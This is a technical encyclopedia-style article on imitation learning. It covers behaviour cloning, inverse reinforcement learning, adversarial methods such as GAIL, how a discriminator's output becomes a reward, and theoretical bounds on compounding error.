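# Learned and co-adapted reward functions in imitation learning

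## Imitation learning and the sources of its reward

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system, called the learner, learns to act from demonstrations. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and text generation. The demonstrations come from a demonstrator, which can be a person, a motion-capture recording, an already trained controller or a stronger language model. Some methods have the learner copy the demonstrator's actions directly. Others turn the demonstrations into a reward, a number that scores what the learner does, and train the learner to increase it. The reward may stay the same throughout training, or it may change in response to what the learner currently does, in which case it is called a co-adapted reward.

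Demonstrations are attractive because good rewards are hard to write by hand. As Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians, and few competent drivers could put a weight on each. A reward for walking is also hard to write, since rewarding forward progress alone often produces lopsided gaits with flailing limbs.

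### States, actions, rewards and returns

The example in this section is a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained this humanoid, which is 1.62 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms, to reproduce short motion-capture clips. Its state is a list of 197 numbers giving the positions, rotations and velocities of its body parts, and how far through the clip it should be. Its action is a list of 36 numbers that set target angles for the joints, thirty times a second. The policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, is here a neural network that maps a state to a probability distribution over actions.

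After each action the learner receives a reward $r_t$. The discounted return adds the rewards up over an episode and counts later ones for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy $\pi$ with a high return. Policy-gradient methods do this by making actions that turned out well more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, PPO, which runs the current policy for a batch of steps and collects rewards. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each action, which is the return that followed it minus the return that a second network had predicted from that state. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A clipping rule removes any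 gain from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round. The updated policy then collects a new batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any such restraint.

PPO needs only the values of the reward, not its formula or derivative, so an engineer can substitute a different reward between batches. The network that predicts returns will be out of date for a while, because it learned from the old reward, but the algorithm still runs.

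One more quantity makes it possible to state what imitation is aiming at. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The return is then $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so a learner whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's gets the same return as the demonstrator under every reward on states and actions, including the unwritten one the demonstrator had in mind.

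### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward. It fits the policy by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. For the humanoid, this requires joint commands, but motion capture records only poses. The example therefore assumes that the demonstrator is a finished controller with a log of its commands.

The trouble is that the learner practises only on states that the demonstrator reached. Once deployed, it makes a small error, leans a little further than the demonstrator ever leaned, and has no example to follow there. Its next action is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the learner errs on the demonstrator's states, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, without discounting.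 Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which a first error can occur, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect. A twenty-second walk at thirty actions a second has 600 steps. With one error per thousand steps, the bound allows a loss of 360 out of a possible 600, compared with 0.6 if errors did not compound. Some problems reach the quadratic rate, so better analysis cannot remove it in general.

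*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the learner gives the demonstrator's action a lower probability. The analysis assumed a deterministic demonstrator whose policy the learner can represent, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these assumptions, the gap in total reward between the demonstrator and the clone grows only linearly with the horizon, and it does not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. In a test on a simulated two-legged walker, longer episodes did not make the clone worse relative to the demonstrator.

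Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as joint angles. They constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic learned policy grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The construction pairs two systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. No smooth, deterministic policy can both copy the demonstrator and keep both systems steady, so small errors grow in one of them.

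These two results are compatible. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues depends on matching the demonstrator's action distribution very closely, in a sense that cannot be achieved when a deterministic demonstrator acts in a continuous space. The exponential result concerns the worst case, so one well-behaved walker does not refute it. It also does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies whose randomness depends strongly on the state, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But when the system itself is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential error is unavoidable in the worst case for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. A humanoid that falls over when its motors go slack seems closer to the unstable case than to the stable one.

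A reward helps because it lets the learner practise. The humanoid tries its own steps, makes its own mistakes, and receives a score in the states it actually reaches. The remaining problem is how to find the reward.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and identified its main defect, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. To choose among these rewards, they proposed a heuristic that prefers the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives.

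Abbeel and Ng turned this into a procedure for imitation. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For the humanoid the features might be forward speed, the height of the pelvis and the bend of each knee. A policy's discounted feature totals, $\mu(\pi)$, then determine its return, which is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The algorithm is a loop:

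1. Start from an arbitrary policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise train a new policy to convergence on the new reward, estimate its feature totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has nearly the same feature totals as the demonstrator. Its return is therefore close to the demonstrator's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a modest number of rounds, but the last set of weights need not resemble the demonstrator's reward.

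Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more principled way to resolve the ambiguity. Among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path beyond what that match requires. Under it, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least where actions have certain outcomes. Gradient ascent finds the best weights, and the gradient is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus those expected from the learner under the current weights. If the demonstrator lifts its knees more than the learner does, the weight on knee height goes up. Ziebart and colleagues collected data on more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving around Pittsburgh, fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the rest. The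 model's most likely route agreed with the driver's route over 79 per cent of the distance, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route.

That gradient depends on the learner's behavior, so each change to the reward requires recomputing how the learner would behave. A recursive calculation can do this on a road map with 300,000 segments. No such calculation is available for a humanoid, so each round requires another full run of reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues needed 61 million samples, or about 23 days of simulated time at thirty actions a second, to train their humanoid to walk with one fixed reward. At that rate, thirty rounds of fitting the reward would take close to two billion samples.

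Ho and Ermon explain why inverse reinforcement learning takes so much computation. In their analysis, it amounts to matching the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. The reward makes state-action pairs that the learner visits too rarely more valuable, and those it visits too often less valuable. The classic algorithms solve the whole reinforcement-learning problem again after every change to the reward.

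### Writing the reward down

With motion capture there is a cheaper option. The recording specifies where each limb should be at each moment, so an engineer can reward the learner for being close to it, frame by frame. This is a tracking reward. The idea is older than *DeepMimic*: Abbeel and Ng mention a robot arm from 1997 whose reward penalised the squared distance from a demonstrated path. Peng and colleagues combined four comparisons with the recording:

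$$r_t = 0.65\,r_t^{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_t^{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_t^{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_t^{\text{centre of mass}}$$

Each term is the exponential of a negative squared error. For the pose,

$$r_t^{\text{pose}} = \exp\Big[-2\sum_j \lVert \hat q_t^{\,j} \ominus q_t^{\,j}\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\hat q_t^{\,j}$ is the recorded orientation of joint $j$, $q_t^{\,j}$ is the learner's, and the difference is an angle in radians. A perfect match gives 1. If each of the humanoid's twelve joints is off by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, the pose term is 0.79. At half a radian each it is 0.0025, and a learner that far away gains almost nothing from a small improvement. The factor of 2 sets how quickly the reward fades, and the other three terms have factors of their own (0.1, 40 and 10). The designers picked these numbers once and kept them.

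With this reward, the humanoid reached 98.5 per cent of the maximum return for walking and 73 per cent for a backflip. Peng and colleagues also started episodes at random points in the clip and ended them when the humanoid fell, and they found both measures critical for the acrobatic skills. The approach suits fewer tasks than inverse reinforcement learning, because success has to mean reproducing a particular trajectory. It would not suit driving, since a car that retraced a demonstrated drive would meet different traffic and crash.

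### When the reward changes

These methods differ in when the reward changes. A tracking reward with constant factors never changes, and neither does a frozen reward, which is learned from data before the learner starts training on it. In classic inverse reinforcement learning, the reward changes only after the learner has converged, so each round is still an ordinary problem with a stationary goal.

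A co-adapted reward changes while the learner is still learning. Ho and Ermon describe an early version that does not wait for convergence. Each round samples the current policy, fits the reward to the gap between the policy and the demonstrator, and improves the policy by a single step. This takes far less computation per round, but the learner's own behaviour keeps changing the reward it is trying to maximise. The adjustment may come from a discriminator, which is a classifier that keeps learning to separate demonstrations from the learner's output, from a tolerance that narrows as the learner's errors shrink, or from a trainer, which is an agent whose actions are the rewards.

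Most borderline cases can be settled by asking whether the reward for a given state and action would be different had the learner behaved differently earlier in training. If the factor of 2 in the pose term rose to 4 on a schedule fixed in advance, the reward would change but would not be co-adapted, because the change would not depend on the learner's behavior. The reward would be co-adapted if the factor rose whenever the humanoid's average error fell below some level.

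A curriculum of tasks can respond to the learner just as closely without altering the reward. The humanoid might walk on flat ground until it stops falling and then move on to stairs, with the same rule scoring each step. Starting episodes at random points in the clip also changes what the humanoid practises but not how it is scored.

Teacher-student distillation is easier to confuse with co-adaptation, because a second policy takes part in training and reacts to what the learner does. But this teacher supplies actions, not rewards. One example is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The learner acts, the teacher labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains by supervised learning on all the labels collected so far. Training on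 the states the learner actually reaches reduces compounding error. If the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. However, DAgger needs a teacher that can label unfamiliar states, so a motion-capture clip cannot fill that role.

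## Adversarial imitation, where a classifier supplies the reward

Nobody can ask a motion-capture clip what to do in an unfamiliar state, but a clip can still serve as one side of a comparison. Adversarial imitation trains a discriminator alongside the learner and rewards behaviour with a high $D$, the discriminator's probability that a sample came from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and derived it from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. (In their own formulas $D$ is the opposite probability, that the sample came from the learner.)

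### From a search over rewards to a classifier

Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ for the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, $\mathbb{E}_E[r]$ for the demonstrator's return, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning solves

$$\max_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big)\Big)$$

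The solution is a reward under which the demonstrator does well compared with the best policy available. Finding the inner maximum takes a full reinforcement-learning run, which is why the classic methods require so much computation.

Ho and Ermon let $r$ be any function of state and action, and subtracted a penalty $\psi(r)$ to keep it from overfitting. They then asked which policy comes out at the end if one learns this reward and afterwards trains on it. They proved that it is the policy that solves

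$$\min_\pi\Big[\max_r\big(\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\psi(r)\big)-\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big]$$

In this form, the inner maximization finds, for each candidate policy, the reward under which that policy scores furthest below the demonstrator. The outer minimization then finds the policy for which that gap is smallest.

The penalty determines what kind of imitation results. With no penalty, the learner must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, since the reward could magnify any remaining difference without limit. Exact matching is impractical because a few recorded walks cover almost none of a humanoid's possible states, and the learner could not visit the rest. Restricting $r$ to weighted sums of hand-picked features gives the method of Abbeel and Ng, which scales to large problems but cannot correct differences that the features don't capture.

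GAIL uses a penalty between these extremes. It applies to rewards that are positive everywhere:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_E\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big]$$

The logarithm makes the penalty very large if the demonstrator's own actions earn almost nothing, and the first term cancels any gain from simply inflating the demonstrator's reward. Every positive $r$ equals $-\log(1-D)$ for some $D$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the inner maximum leaves $\mathbb{E}_E[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]$, which is the ordinary training objective of a classifier that labels demonstration samples 1 and learner samples 0. With a weight $\lambda$ on the entropy, the full objective is

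$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_E[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

For a fixed learner the best discriminator has a simple formula. A single state-action pair contributes $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the demonstrator's and the learner's occupancy measures at that pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}$$

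So the logit of an optimal discriminator is the log of the density ratio: how much more often the demonstrator visits this pair than the learner does. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective, with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to one and $m$ as their average, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)-2\log 2$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The sum of the two terms is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (many textbooks halve it), which is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. Apart from the entropy term, GAIL minimises this divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, and it uses the classifier to estimate the divergence from samples.

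### The training loop and its first results

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a classifier tries to tell them from real ones. There the image network learns from the classifier's derivatives. GAIL does not need derivatives through the physics of a robot or simulator, because it uses only the value of $D$, as a reward. Each round has four steps:

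1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising $D$ on demonstration samples and lowering it on the new recordings.
3. Give each recorded state-action pair the reward $-\log(1-D)$, using the updated discriminator.
4. Take one policy-gradient step on these rewards, with a limit on how far the policy may move, and return to step 1.

One policy step per round is enough in principle. When the discriminator $D$ is at its optimum, a small change in the policy changes the objective by the same amount whether or not $D$ readjusts, so the learner can treat the reward as fixed for that step. If $D$ has taken only a single gradient step, it may be some way from its optimum, so the argument holds only roughly.

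Ho and Ermon tested the loop in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns on six of the tasks, using the smallest set of demonstrations for each.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Demonstrator | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
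|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | – | −67 |

On the humanoid, cloning still reached only 59 per cent of the demonstrator's return with 240 demonstrations. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse there than a random policy, and a small entropy bonus improved its score only to −32. GAIL also needed many samples from the environment. The humanoid run used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 samples, or 75 million in all, and Ho and Ermon estimated that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the demonstrators on the true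 reward.

GAIL's advantage over cloning in the 2016 results is partly due to how the demonstrations were prepared. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated the set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explain that it keeps only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder. They report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full recordings. The 2016 results are therefore good evidence that adversarial imitation copes with sparse data, but weaker evidence that cloning fails at locomotion.

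### What the reward measures

A problem with one state, one step and two actions shows how this reward depends on the learner's policy. In this example, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the discriminator is always optimal. The table shows the reward for each action as the learner's probabilities change, first using the logit and then GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$.

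| Learner's A / B | $D$ for A, B | Logit reward for A, B | GAIL reward for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.80, 0.20 | +1.39, −1.39 | 1.61, 0.22 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.57, 0.33 | +0.29, −0.69 | 0.85, 0.41 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47, 0.67 | −0.12, +0.69 | 0.64, 1.10 |

In the last row, the learner gets a penalty for A, the demonstrator's favourite action, and a bonus for B, because it now chooses A slightly more often than the demonstrator does. The reward measures this deviation, not how good each action is. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, both actions earn the same reward. If a designer froze the reward from the first row and kept training on it, the learner would end up picking A every time.

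The average reward is also easy to misread. Under the logit reward, the learner's average is −0.83, −0.10, 0 and −0.04 in the four rows. This average equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner to the demonstrator, so it cannot exceed zero, which it reaches at a perfect match. Under GAIL's reward, a perfect match averages 0.69, and a learner that never does anything the demonstrator does averages zero.

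### Turning the classifier's output into a reward

The two reward columns differ even though they use the same discriminator. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) separates estimating the density ratio from mapping it to a reward, and treats the mapping as its own design choice. The paper lists four mappings that people had derived or proposed, and adds a fifth, DAIL, that a language model found. Below, $\ell$ is the logit. A logit of −2 means the learner does something about seven times as often as the demonstrator, and +2 means the reverse.

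| Mapping | Reward | At logit −2 | At logit 0 | At logit +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GAIL-heuristic | $\log D$ | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| AIRL | $\log D-\log(1-D)=\ell$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | $D^3/\big(D^2+(1-D)^2\big)$ | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Averaged over the learner's behaviour, FAIRL's reward equals minus a valid divergence. But the learner treats the ratio as fixed during each step, and with FAIRL's formula, unlike the others, this gives the wrong direction. In the first row of the two-action example, FAIRL gives a reward of −5.5 for A and +0.35 for B, which pushes the learner further from the demonstrator. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL did poorly on all their benchmarks, and suggest that its unbounded penalties are the cause.

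The other mappings all increase with the logit, so they rank any two actions in the same order. They differ in sign, which matters whenever an episode can end early. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies compare, since they all collect the same extra amount. If the length varies, a positive constant rewards the learner for prolonging the episode and a negative one rewards it for stopping. Most implementations give zero reward after the episode ends, so a mapping that is positive everywhere makes any continuation better than termination.

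Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example in which this makes imitation fail. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An optimal discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a $D$ of 0.5, since that move makes up half of both trajectories. It gives the final move 2/3 and the backward move 0. Under GAIL's reward, with natural logarithms, the rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The detour's return is higher because the backward move lets the learner collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time.

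They saw the same bias in experiments. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, they replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so that every step gave a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. The learner still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's, without seeing any demonstrations, and it outperformed behaviour cloning. High scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, the same reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

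Switching to $\log D$ reverses the bias, and the learner then tends to end episodes early on tasks where survival matters. The logit can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the learner again does best by finishing quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by treating a finished episode as if the learner stayed in a special terminal state for ever. They let the discriminator assign that state a reward like any other, instead of assuming it is worth zero. The terminal state gets a high reward if the demonstrator finishes quickly, because it then appears often in the demonstrations, and a low reward if the demonstrator never falls. With this change their learner mastered the arm tasks.

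The same work reused old experience, which cut the practice needed by about a factor of ten. With this reuse, the discriminator compares the demonstrations with a mixture of the learner's past policies, so the reward measures how far the learner has deviated recently, not exactly how far it deviates now. A correction exists in principle, but Kostrikov and colleagues left it out and found training worked well without it.

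### A search for a better mapping

Chirra and colleagues started their search from the four hand-designed mappings. They repeatedly gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini the code and scores for pairs of mappings and asked it to combine them into a better one. To score a candidate, they used it to train a learner to convergence on a simplified Space Invaders game, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations. This distance is roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. The search covered 200 candidates in three hours.

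The best mapping found by the search was $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1]$, which simplifies to the fraction in the table. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20 per cent and raised the normalised return by 12.5 per cent relative to GAIL, the best of the starting mappings. On two other games, it clearly beat all four starting mappings. On five simulated robot tasks, its mean score was significantly higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below that of the plain logit. It also outperformed GAIL with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

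Their explanation is that the new mapping gives almost no reward to very poor behaviour. Most of the learner's logits during training fell between −1 and 0, with a tail of near-random behaviour reaching down to about −2. At −2, GAIL still gives 18 per cent of the reward it gives for a perfect match, while the new mapping gives less than 1 per cent. Two simpler S-shaped curves, which fall off more slowly, did worse. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from only one game.

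The gain depends on how the discriminator is trained. Averaged over three games, with 1 as the demonstrator's score, the new mapping beat GAIL by 0.85 to 0.73 with the gradient penalty that Chirra and colleagues used during the search, and by 0.80 to 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the discriminator's weights. Without any such constraint, GAIL led by 0.85 to 0.80, and with an entropy bonus it led by 0.73 to 0.61. The new mapping is also always positive, so it still rewards survival, which helps in arcade games but would hurt on the arm tasks. The robot tasks could not reveal this effect because they had a fixed length. The mapping also doesn't correspond to any known divergence, so the convergence theory for the older mappings doesn't apply to it.

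### Imitation as a game

A different line of theory treats imitation as a game between two players, without a classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proposed an early version. As Ho and Ermon describe it, the reward is again a weighted sum of known features, but the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The learner picks a policy, and the opponent then picks the weights that are worst for the learner, putting all the weight on the feature where it falls furthest short of the demonstrator. A learner that does well in this game does well under every allowed weighting, and it may beat the demonstrator if it can improve on all features at once.

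The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the features. When Ho and Ermon ran this method on their four-legged Ant task with four demonstrations, it scored −5,744, far below a random policy's −70.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extended the game to general classes of functions. A moment here is the expected total of some function $f(s,a)$ over an episode. The opponent chooses $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ to make the learner's moment differ from the demonstrator's as much as possible, and the learner chooses its policy to keep that difference small:

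$$\min_\pi\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac1T\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

The opponent's $f$ acts as a cost function, so the learner's reward is $-f$. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, the value of the game is zero. GAIL solves this game or a close variant of it, with the discriminator as the opponent.

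The game also makes it possible to test what updating the reward contributes. Swamy and colleagues derived AdRIL, an algorithm that gives a reward of 1 on demonstration samples and a slightly negative reward on samples from the learner's earlier rounds. It recomputes the negative part every round. An older method, SQIL, is almost the same except that its reward never updates. On the simulated robot tasks they tried, SQIL's performance collapsed during training, while AdRIL's did not and ended above GAIL's. This comparison is fairly clean and favours co-adaptation, but it is small, with five runs per method.

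### Does practice with a learned reward avoid compounding error?

The game leads to the standard argument for adversarial imitation over cloning. Swamy and colleagues state it for rewards between −1 and 1 and episodes of $T$ steps, and it runs as follows:

1. The true reward, which nobody has written down, belongs to the class from which the opponent chooses.
2. The learner can practise, so the opponent compares the states that the learner reaches, as well as its actions in them.
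3. Training ends near an equilibrium, where no function in the class separates learner from demonstrator by more than $\varepsilon$ per step.
4. The true reward cannot separate them by more than that either. Summed over the episode, the learner's shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon T$.
5. For a clone that errs by $\varepsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's states, the corresponding bound is of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

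So the adversarial learner's shortfall grows linearly with the length of the episode, and the clone's grows quadratically.

Each step of the argument is valid, but the two $\varepsilon$'s measure different things. Take a 600-step walk along a cliff, where the learner steps off at the start with probability 0.06 and then loses one point at every remaining step. Its expected loss is about 36 points. Cloning's $\varepsilon$ is averaged over the demonstrator's states, where the learner has a 6 per cent error at one step out of 600. The average is 0.0001, and $0.0001\times600^2$ is 36. The adversarial $\varepsilon$ for the same policy also counts the time spent at the bottom, so it averages 0.06, and $0.06\times600$ is again 36. Practice has the advantage of making the error visible, but the bounds don't show that an adversarial learner would reach a smaller loss from the same demonstrations.

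Swamy and colleagues recognise much of this. They prove that when the demonstrator cannot recover from a mistake, there are problems in which a fixed rate of wrong actions produces a performance gap that grows quadratically with episode length, however the learner was trained. Keeping $\varepsilon$ constant in the adversarial game then requires mistakes to become rarer as episodes get longer. They also note that the tighter bound comes with a much harder search. In a branching problem with two actions and 20 steps, a cloning method makes 20 separate two-way choices, while an adversarial learner may have to search over $2^{20}$, or about a million, complete paths.

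The first premise can also fail when demonstrators act on information that the learner never sees, which is the setting of *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). If the true reward depends on that information, nobody can evaluate the functions in the game, so the game cannot be solved directly.

Foster and colleagues changed the unit of comparison from $\varepsilon$ to the number of demonstrations, $n$. In these terms, their guarantee for cloning with the logarithmic loss is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

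$$J(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}})-J(\pi_{\text{learner}})\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If each step pays at most 1, then $R$ is at most $T$, which gives the linear growth.

The proof avoids compounding by considering whole trajectories. Suppose for simplicity that both policies are deterministic. The learner and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at least once during an episode is the same on the demonstrator's trajectories as on the learner's. The learner loses no reward if they never disagree, and at most $R$ if they do. The logarithmic loss bounds the probability of disagreement, so the bound on lost reward has no extra factor of $T$.

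Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which every imitation algorithm falls short by at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it knows the dynamics completely and may query the demonstrator during practice. Practising without the demonstrator can teach an algorithm only the dynamics, so adversarial imitation cannot beat that rate on this problem either. This result doesn't rule out gains on other problems, and Foster and colleagues note that earlier work had found a better dependence on $T$ for learners that know the dynamics or can practise without querying.

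Adversarial imitation may still have an advantage where the assumptions behind the upper bound fail:

- If the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, the classical form of cloning can again suffer an error that multiplies with $T$. In one experiment a small language model imitated another at closing brackets in the right order, and the shortfall did grow with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer.
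- A learner with a separate rule for each step is back to a quadratic bound. Almost all neural-network policies share their parameters across steps, so this case is rare.
- With a random demonstrator, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, but this is equally true of methods that query the demonstrator.

The upper bound also requires complete trajectories, but the GAIL experiments used subsampled ones. The exponential lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for unstable systems does not apply to a learner that practises in the environment.

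Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still claim, in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, that adversarial imitation overcomes compounding error, and they prove a bound for a finite set of states. After enough rounds of training, the remaining shortfall is of order $T/\sqrt{n}$, multiplied by a factor for the number of states and actions. Their policies have a separate rule for each step, and their demonstrator is random. In that setting, the worst-case cloning bound of Foster and colleagues is of order $T^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, so the adversarial bound is better by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, or about 24 for a 600-step walk. Both are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller, and the factor comes from using a separate rule for each step, which engineers rarely do.

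The theory thus shows no general advantage for adversarial imitation over cloning in the number of demonstrations needed, but the experiments suggest one when demonstrations are scarce. On the half-cheetah task, Swamy and colleagues found that AdRIL learned a strong policy from far less data than cloning needed, although cloning caught up once it had enough.

Cloning first and then continuing with adversarial training could combine the benefits of both. Ho and Ermon expected this to speed up learning considerably, but the results have mostly been disappointing. Xu and colleagues cite four studies in which the cloned policy quickly got worse when adversarial training began. Their analysis explains that this happens because the reward starts out random and the learner spends its first rounds following it. They propose taking the initial reward from the clone as well, using the logarithm of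 the probability that the clone gives to each action. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, that logarithm equals the true reward plus the change in expected future value from one state to the next. Those changes cancel over an episode except at the start, so this reward gives the same difference between any two policies as the true reward. Starting from both the cloned policy and this reward gave a better bound than adversarial training from scratch, under mild assumptions, and better results than existing adversarial methods in their experiments.

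## Whether the learned reward can be reused without its learner

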